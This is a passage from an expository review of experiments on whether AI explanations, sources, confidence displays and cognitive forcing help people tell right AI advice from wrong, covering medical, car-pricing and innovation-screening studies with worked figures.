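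The dilemma is weak partly because people do not verify everything they could. The doctor will order a biopsy of the mole that the program classifies as cancerous, but probably not of the many that it clears, so a cancer the program misses may go unnoticed. If an explanation showed that the program had reacted to a shadow, the doctor could use it to decide which of the cleared moles to examine again. In other cases the explanation makes verification practical, as with the path drawn through a maze.

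When nobody can verify a decision, an explanation can still justify rejecting it, even if it could never justify accepting it. An explanation that mentions race gives the bank a reason to investigate, although leaving race out shows very little. Robbins would reply that nobody can tell whether the explanation is accurate, just as nobody can judge a translation without knowing the original language. But researchers can check how well an explanation predicts the model's other answers without knowing how the model works internally. Some of the outputs that Robbins treats as unverifiable can also be partly checked. An employer cannot show that one candidate was the best, but can compare the later performance of people hired with and without the program.

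### Reliability without an explanation

A good record may justify reliance by itself. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they were justified by evidence that it did. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had argued in 2018 that people can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow every step. Signs of reliability include tests against known results and a history of successful use. Lange similarly bases deference on demonstrated reliability.

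The main difficulty is deciding which cases the record covers. Suppose a diagnostic program is right for 95% of 1,000 patients. It might be right for 98% of 900 of them and only 68% of the other 100, who have an unusual condition. The overall figure would badly mislead a patient in the smaller group who relied on it. Drug trials have the same problem, and researchers deal with it by reporting results for separate groups, but they have to know which groups to separate. An explanation can help identify those groups if it shows that the program ignores a feature that makes some patients different. On this view, explanations are useful mainly for finding where a system might be unreliable, and further tests then show whether it is.

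### Testing that no single user can do

The sceptical argument imagines one person facing one adviser, but a patient does not have to test a drug or a surgeon alone. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose similar support for AI systems that find, produce and pass on knowledge. Before wide release, a system would have to show competence in each field by agreed standards. It would also have to set out its reasoning so that others could prove it wrong, and be honest about the limits of its knowledge. The proposal surrounds these systems with public safeguards:

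- secure credentials that identify a system's owner and version
- signed records of where content came from and who authorised it
- limits, set with public participation, on the errors that are acceptable in fields such as medicine and law
- public logs of corrections, and a way for people to seek redress.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that provenance shows who produced a claim, not whether it is true. The safeguards would also have gaps if major developers refused to take part, and somebody could misuse the records for surveillance. The whole team works for Google, which benefits if people trust AI, and this also matters under Goldman's test of interests.

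Users now have to take the institutions' word instead, but that is an easier problem, because evaluators can mark a system's past answers even if they could not have produced them, and users can compare evaluators who have different interests and methods. Forethought suggests having organisations with different political affiliations verify the same claims about an AI system, so that more people have a verifier they can trust. Users would still have to notice the results. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that people form impressions of trustworthiness from minimal cues, so they may distrust a well-tested system and trust an untested one.

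Institutions have the most difficulty with a system that knows more than any evaluator. Marchal and colleagues expect that evaluators would have to judge such a system by whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent. Testability offers the most protection of the three, because false reasoning can be plausible and wrong answers can be consistent with one another.

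## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

Testing an AI system on its own shows how often it is right, but not what people will do with its answers. To study that, researchers usually assign participants at random to answer questions alone, with the AI's answer, or with the AI's answer and an explanation.

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who saw the AI's answer and explanation with people who saw only the answer. Comparing them with people who worked alone shows the combined effect of the answer and the explanation. Some experiments also include a meaningless explanation, much as drug trials include a placebo, and this can change the conclusion. In the data on fake hotel reviews that Guo, Ustun and Hullman re-examined, highlighting random words produced most of the benefit of real highlights.

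Experiments also differ in when people see the advice. In a sequential experiment, people answer first, then see the advice and can change their answer. In a concurrent one, they see the advice from the start. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the sequential method and 4 the concurrent one, so some used both. The first answer in a sequential experiment shows what people would have said without the advice. But committing to an answer may make them think harder than they normally would, so sequential experiments may understate overreliance.

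### Agreement, trust and discernment

Many studies report that people agreed with an AI more often when it explained its answers. Suppose an AI answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and explanations raise the number of its answers that people accept from 70 to 80. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Correct decisions |
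|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54 (72%) | 16 (64%) | 63 |
| Explanation helps people spot right answers | 64 (85%) | 16 (64%) | 73 |
| Explanation makes people accept 80% of everything | 60 (80%) | 20 (80%) | 65 |
| Explanation hides the mistakes | 55 (73%) | 25 (100%) | 55 |

Agreement rises by the same amount in each case, but the number of correct decisions rises by ten, rises by two or falls by eight. Even an increase in correct decisions doesn't prove that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. People who accept 80% of all advice no longer distinguish the two at all, and they make more correct decisions than before only because they follow a fairly good adviser more often. To measure discernment, researchers have to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

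Trust questionnaires measure discernment even less well, because people rate the whole system and don't indicate which of its answers they would reject. In 2020, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared several ways of evaluating explanations in two online experiments and one in-person study. People's opinions of the explanations did not predict how well they made decisions with them. Neither did their ability to use the explanations to predict the AI's answer, a standard test of explainability called simulatability. An explanation can therefore do well on this test without improving decisions.

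Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of answer. Their search returned 729 results, of which 22 papers met this and their other conditions. In 7 of these experiments, the intervention, such as adding an explanation, made people better at following the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. In 5 it made them worse at this, and in 6 it had no clear effect. This count doesn't show how large the effects were, and the experiments are hard to compare because researchers haven't agreed on a standard measure.

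### Results before current chatbots

The best-known early experiment is in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues. Participants either judged whether reviews were positive or answered law-school logic questions. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so following the AI more often would not by itself raise scores. To improve, participants had to follow it on the right questions. With a much more accurate AI, anything that made people follow it more often would raise their scores.

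Explanations added nothing to the benefit of seeing the AI's answer and confidence. They made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations had no additional effect over the AI's predictions alone.

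A larger meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (about 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points). So AI advice usually helped people, but they would often have done better by copying it.

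Explanations from the AI made no detectable difference to these results, which depended much more on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the human-AI team outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested older kinds of AI that gave explanations as highlights or scores instead of fluent paragraphs.

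### Medical students and a fallible adviser

Language models can write a persuasive paragraph for almost any answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested the effect of such paragraphs on 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. For each question, the students chose the best of five medicines for a patient, though the paper describes the task as diagnosis. GPT-4o's advice was right 73.4% of the time, and the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

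Each student worked through 15 cases in three steps.

1. They divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines according to how likely each was to be correct.
2. They predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make them.
3. They saw the advice, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again.

The main measure is the final probability students assigned to the correct medicine. The overall figures below are averages of the two results, weighted by how often the AI was right.

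| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 87.4% | 14.3% | 68.0% |
| Advice with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% | 71.3% |
| Putting everything on the AI's first choice | 100% | 0% | 73.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the net gain is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. Students with and without explanations had lower overall accuracy than someone who simply copied the AI. Explanations moved students closer to copying it, closing half the gap when the AI was right and about a third when it was wrong. That shift is enough to account for the gain.

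*AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft, reports different figures in its introduction: a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right, a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong and a net gain of 3.2. These are inconsistent, because the first two imply a net gain of only about 1.9. The 3.2 comes from effects of 6.0 and 4.4 points reported later in the draft. The revised paper's figures add up and are the ones to use.

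Explanations had much larger effects on some decisions than on average. When students initially favoured the right medicine and the AI recommended a wrong one, their final answer was right 35.7% of the time without an explanation and only 21.3% with one. When students started out wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised the share of right final answers from 74.6% to 88.4%. The average loss from bad advice was small partly because many students didn't know the answers to the questions that the AI got wrong, so their accuracy on those questions could not fall much.

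Explanations also made students more certain of wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by summing the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised this score from 0.840 to 0.886. For a student considering only two medicines, certainty in the favourite would rise from about 91% to about 94%.

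Some of the advice gave two medicines with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. The researchers had expected this to protect students from bad explanations. But when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with this kind of advice, compared with 3.1 points with single recommendations. The difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it may be chance. There is no sign that stating the uncertainty helped, though the result isn't good evidence that it made things worse.

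### Behaving as if the AI were more accurate

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. Suppose a student has no idea which of the five medicines is right and gives each a 20% probability. If the AI recommends one and is right 73% of the time, the student should raise that medicine's probability to 73%. A student who raises it to 88% is behaving as if the AI were right 88% of the time.

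For other starting points, the calculation uses odds. If *R* is the student's odds on the recommended medicine after the advice divided by their odds before it, the implied accuracy is

*R* / (*R* + 4).

The 4 comes from assuming that a mistaken AI is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong medicines. A student who starts at 30% should move to about 82%. Moving to 93% would again imply an accuracy of about 88%.

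| | Implied accuracy when the AI was right | Implied accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Advice with explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

The paper emphasises that students treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Most of that excess was present even without explanations, which added only 4.3 points when the AI was right and 3.4 when it was wrong. Students already gave more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, presumably because they knew some medicine. Explanations barely changed this gap, from 8 points to 9.

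Some of the excess was probably reasonable. The instructions printed in the earlier draft told students only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, from which they might reasonably have guessed 80%. The AI was also probably more reliable on easy questions, so students had good reason to give its advice extra weight on questions they recognised as easy. The increase caused by explanations is stronger evidence of overreliance, because both groups received the same information about the AI's accuracy.

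Two further claims in the paper need more caution. The first is that bad explanations hurt skilled but unsure students most, who lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. A regression in the earlier draft found no reliable evidence that the effect of explanations depended on skill and confidence together. The second is that explaining every AI-assisted diagnosis in the world would be worth $1.82 billion a year. The inputs are 500 million diagnoses, a gain of 3.3 points and $11,000 per error, which multiply to about $180 billion, about 100 times the published value. Exam questions answered by students are a poor basis for either figure.

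Other medical experiments show harm from explanations more consistently than benefit. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. In a study of skin conditions by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, though experienced doctors were more resilient.

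### Used cars and a newer model

Mishra and colleagues tested explanations from a more recent model, GPT-5.1, on a task that ordinary people can do. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria listings for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of the full set.

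| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points, but that figure alone does not show whether they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People accepted more right advice and possibly slightly more wrong advice, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, accepting more of it was enough to raise the share of correct decisions.

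Participants' average accuracy stayed below the AI's 75% with every version of the advice. They got 61.8% of decisions right with the least information and 66.9% with the most. They overruled the AI in 30.5% of all decisions. The AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases, so overruling it introduced more than twice as many mistakes as it corrected.

The experiment also tested showing some participants what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the written specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. This made them accept more correct advice (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but also more wrong advice (64.2% instead of 58.1%). Seeing the two partial verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its partial verdicts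 agreed.

Agreement between assessments based on different evidence may well be a good sign outside the experiment, and the participants had no way of knowing that it was uninformative here. Their response may therefore be more reasonable in practice than the experiment made it look.

### Screening new ideas

Experimenters can check answers in medicine and car pricing against known correct answers, but many professional judgements, such as which new ideas deserve support, can't be checked this way. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on such decisions. In it, 228 evaluators assessed 48 real entries to a 2024 health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports social innovation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes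 72 of the evaluators as experts and the other 156 as non-expert community screeners.

Lane and colleagues had some evaluators work alone and showed others GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, either by itself or with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than working alone. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the recommendation more often but did not further improve their decisions. Lane and colleagues link this compliance to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent their assessments of an entry were across criteria. They suggest that evaluators took a coherent rationale as a sign that the recommendation was sound.

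The researchers later interpreted their results less favourably. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), found that AI-assisted screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Harvard's summary of that version presents the stricter decisions as a sign of rigour. In the later paper, the researchers warn that rationales may have led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential. More rejections are an improvement only if the rejected ideas were weak. Mistaken rejections are especially harmful at the first stage of a competition, because later judges can still remove a weak idea that passes but may never see a good one that fails.

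Wright's (2026) press report, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes what appears to be a newer version of the paper. In that version, bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not, and the rationales discouraged people from overruling mistaken recommendations. According to the 2025 abstract, however, people with explained recommendations also did better than people working alone. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving decisions beyond what the bare recommendation achieved. Wright's headline goes further than the 2025 result, in which explanations did not measurably harm overall decision quality.

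The researchers in this study used an expert panel's judgement as the standard for a good decision. If the panel also undervalued unusual ideas, agreement with it would be a poor measure of quality. This would affect the comparison between explained and unexplained recommendations less, because the researchers used the same standard for both.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used participants with little experience of the task, and 7 used a simulated AI. Novices have less knowledge with which to catch a bad explanation, so the results may exaggerate the danger for experts. The results are more relevant to people who ask a chatbot about health or law, because those people are usually novices too.

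The stakes are also small. Mishra and colleagues paid each participant a fixed £2.50 for about 17 minutes, so nobody earned more by examining the cars carefully. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their maze experiments that higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance. But bad explanations still misled students in Khanna and colleagues' study, even though the students were paid according to the accuracy of their probability estimates and a patients' charity received more when they did well.

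Whether explanations seem to help overall depends largely on the AI error rate the experimenter chooses. If the two effects that Khanna and colleagues measured stayed the same, the net result would change with the AI's accuracy as follows.

| AI's accuracy | Net effect of explanations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.4 |
| 50% | +0.7 |
| 73% | +3.3 |
| 95% | +5.7 |

The effects of explanations would probably change with the AI's accuracy, since people who know that an AI is nearly always right will follow it without an explanation. Misleading explanations would also be much more harmful if the AI failed mainly on questions that people could answer themselves. The average effect from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to whether another system should explain its advice.

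Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which reduces the total harm from overreliance. They may also write better arguments for the mistakes that remain, which Khanna and colleagues predict will make overreliance worse, though they did not test this. The experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 used different tasks and participants, so they can't show a trend across models, but they make it unlikely that the main finding is peculiar to one model.

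Experiments have found that explanations in the form of arguments for an answer mostly change how often people follow an AI, and do little to improve their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This result has held for online workers, medical students and competition judges, and for both highlights and prose. Such explanations may still sometimes improve discernment. The car experiment, for example, could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 points or more on overall accuracy, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

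The finding also doesn't apply to every kind of rationale. A highlighted path through a hard maze reduced overreliance because people could see where it crossed a wall. The medical students could not check a paragraph about cholesterol drugs this easily unless they already knew enough to choose the medicine themselves.

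## What helps people tell right advice from wrong

If an adviser is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts 80% of its answers at random has calibrated trust but no discernment. A simple measure of discernment is the share of right answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. The table compares this user with three others on 100 yes-or-no questions.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Gap, in percentage points | Correct decisions |
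|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 0 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 0 | 80 |
| Discerning but too cautious | 60 (75%) | 5 (25%) | 50 | 75 |
| Discerning and calibrated | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 50 | 84 |

The cautious user separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the last user does, but rejects so many right ones that they would do better to accept every answer. People only need to know how often the adviser is right to calibrate their trust, but to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, they need information about the particular answer, such as a source to check, a contradiction or an honest statement of doubt.

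### Feedback on earlier answers

People can learn how often an assistant is right if they find out the correct answers afterwards. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, mostly with psychology students (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

1. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They also stated their confidence.
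2. They discussed four of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
3. They discussed a fifth question, on which the assistant always disagreed with their first answer.

Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows how many people switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

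| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of; assistant right half the time (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| The same (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person was confidently right about; assistant wrong (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| The same (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
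| One the person was confident about; assistant right half the time (experiment 4) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People relied more on assistants with better records when they had feedback. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance.

The 67% in experiment 3 reflects people following bad advice. Participants had answered the question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, before the assistant argued for the wrong answer. They were about three times as likely to follow it if the assistant had previously given four right answers as if it had given four wrong ones. Feedback had improved people's calibration to the assistant, but this did not protect them when a reliable assistant made a mistake.

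Following the assistant could still have been a sensible strategy. Someone who initially treats every possible accuracy rate as equally likely should expect the assistant to be right five times in six after seeing it answer four out of four questions correctly. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so they were much less reliable than they thought. If a person who is right 55% of the time disagrees with an assistant that is right five times in six, the assistant is right in about 80% of cases, assuming their errors are independent.

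By the same reasoning, an assistant that has been wrong four times out of four is useful on a question with two options, because the best response is to choose the other answer. Yet 61% of people with such an assistant in experiment 1 switched to its answer. In a survey after the fifth question, this group rated the assistant's reliability only 2.5 out of 7 on average, though by then they had also learned whether its last answer was right.

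During the first four conversations, participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. In the groups without feedback in experiment 3, people who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But they did not go on to distrust an assistant whose false claims they had resisted. Other participants, who saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer, were no better at resisting false hints than true ones. Something in the conversation seems to have helped people tell the difference, perhaps the assistant's difficulty in defending a false position.

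This help depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave an AI assistant an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point with people who were 50% confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where the advantage is smallest.

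Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for the effect of feedback in the experiments from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. In the typical study, people worked through 30 cases in one session without practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

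The difference was largest when the AI explained its advice. Without feedback, people given explained advice did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. With feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Only 24 of the 370 effect sizes were for explained advice with feedback.

Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn to verify the AI's reliability. Feedback could also make people better at the task. None of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without it, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the studies. The researchers call for experiments that make this comparison.

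People also can't get feedback on much of the advice they want. The patient with the headache may learn whether the chatbot was right only when it is too late, and someone who follows career advice never sees how the alternative would have turned out. Without feedback, people may treat their own agreement as evidence. Irons and colleagues suggest this happened in their experiment on science articles. People who saw explanations accepted more answers, and may have trusted the system more because they took their own agreement as a sign that it was accurate.

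### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation usually gives only reasons in favor of the answer it accompanies. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people judge answers better when they also see reasons against them. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's main engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

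| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper's other figures imply slightly different rates of accepting wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted should equal 1 + *r* − 2*a*, where *r* is the share of right answers accepted and *a* is overall accuracy. This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for the two-sided one.

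Traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large with traces as with two-sided arguments, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both groups. These results don't support the abstract's claims that traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness" and that only two-sided arguments improve discernment. The abstract says the same of one-sided arguments as of traces. That description fits one-sided arguments better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but even they raised acceptance of right answers more.

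The paper's results for "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, are consistent with this. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments.

Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons in the main text. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if the judgements were independent, the 7-point difference between two-sided arguments and the answer alone would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. The 15-point improvement in the gap, for both traces and two-sided arguments, would have a standard error of about 10 points. The experiment therefore gives some reason to test two-sided arguments further, but doesn't establish that they work or that they are better than traces.

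Seeing a case for and a case against an AI's answer could plausibly help readers judge whether it is right. In one example, the AI had evaluated an integral correctly. The case for the answer went through the calculation, while the case against it mostly listed possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution. A reader could notice that the calculation contained none of them. Comparing the two cases is informative if the case against a wrong answer tends to identify a real mistake. But a reader who can't judge whether an objection applies may just become more doubtful of everything. In the earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues, written arguments for a right and a wrong answer did not help readers choose between them.

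Two-sided arguments also give people reasons to reject right answers. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge about 66% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 72% with traces.

Whether people found a trace helpful seems to have been a real but weak sign of whether the AI was right, and they reacted to it much more strongly than it deserved. Based on the published rates, the AI was wrong in about 56% of the cases where people found the trace unhelpful and 45% of those where they found it helpful. Yet they accepted only 35.6% of the answers when they found the trace unhelpful, compared with 86.7% when they found it helpful.

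### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources let people check an AI system's answer without relying on the system's own explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links and some with both.

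| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant.

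The option that best helps people tell right advice from wrong doesn't always lead to the best decisions. If acceptance rates stayed the same, sources alone would produce more correct decisions than sources with an explanation only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly about 74% of the time with sources and an explanation, 69% with sources alone, and 90% if they accepted all of its advice.

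Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Even those who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. Because people chose whether to click, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

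The links led to real pages with mostly accurate information. If they had not, the mere appearance of sources might have done harm. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT any question and rate how far they trusted each answer. Some answers had one or five citations, shown as small numbers, and pointing at a number revealed a web address. Some participants saw irrelevant addresses taken from other people's questions.

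In one experiment, citations increased trust even when they were random, though relevant citations increased it more. Five citations didn't increase trust more than one did. People checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, about 10%, and trusted answers less when they checked. The researchers measured trust but not reliance, so the experiment doesn't show that random citations would make people act on wrong answers.

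In this experiment, the researchers found even the relevant citations by searching the web for pages that matched each finished answer. The model had not used these pages, so they can help a reader check the answer but don't show where it came from.

A contradiction inside an explanation can reveal a mistake without any outside source. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

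About seven in ten people still agreed with an answer that its explanation refuted. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That would help only with mistakes that come with a contradiction, and a more capable model may give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

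### Confidence that differs between right and wrong answers

A system can help people tell right advice from wrong by stating more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. It differs from calibration. A system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% confident" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to reject.

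A less accurate AI can therefore be more useful. Suppose a person working alone answers 70% of each kind of question correctly, and can consult one of two AI systems.

| | Steady AI | Sensitive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with high confidence | 100, of which 80 are right | 60, of which 57 are right |
| Answers with low confidence | None | 40, of which 18 are right |
| AI's own score | 80 | 75 |
| Person's best policy | Always follow | Follow only confident answers |
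| Person's score with the AI | 80 | 85 |

The person accepts the sensitive AI's 60 confident answers, of which 57 are right, and answers the other 40 questions alone, getting 28 right. Li and Steyvers identify when an AI's greater sensitivity more than makes up for its lower accuracy. In their experiment, people made better decisions when the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong predictions more sharply.

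The harm comes from mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. In the example, the person accepts all three of the sensitive AI's confident errors. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people often trust an AI more when it states high confidence, even when its information is inaccurate. If a system states high confidence in everything, its confidence can persuade people but doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

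People may also become better calibrated without making better decisions. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores made people's trust follow the AI's accuracy more closely but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

The way a system displays its uncertainty also affects how people use its advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty markings on individual words, on relations within the answer and on the answer as a whole. Markings on words made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. Markings on relations made people less confident in their final answers and less likely to open links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves.

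Some designs reduce overreliance simply by making people accept less advice overall. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments in which marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer made people follow fewer wrong answers. These measures often took extra time and did not reliably help people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbot users from manipulation, reports that in experiments with single decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have.

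An independent first answer is useful because disagreement can show where the AI may be wrong. In the earlier example, where a person is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 80, they disagree on 38 questions, including 14 of the AI's 20 mistakes. If the person carefully checks only those 38, they can find these 14 mistakes but will miss the six questions on which both are wrong.

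The drawback is that the person has to answer all 100 questions first, which may be most of the work the AI was supposed to save. If they have no idea of the answer, as with many medical questions, their first answer is little more than a guess, so disagreement with the AI means little.

Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will use their own judgement afterwards. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered before talking to the assistant, and many still gave up a correct answer. The same was true of the medical students in the study by Khanna and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

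Prompting people to examine AI advice may take them less effort than having them answer first themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Prompts about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought "what if" prompts were more helpful, so choosing between the two by user opinion would have favored the less effective one.

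### How often users question answers

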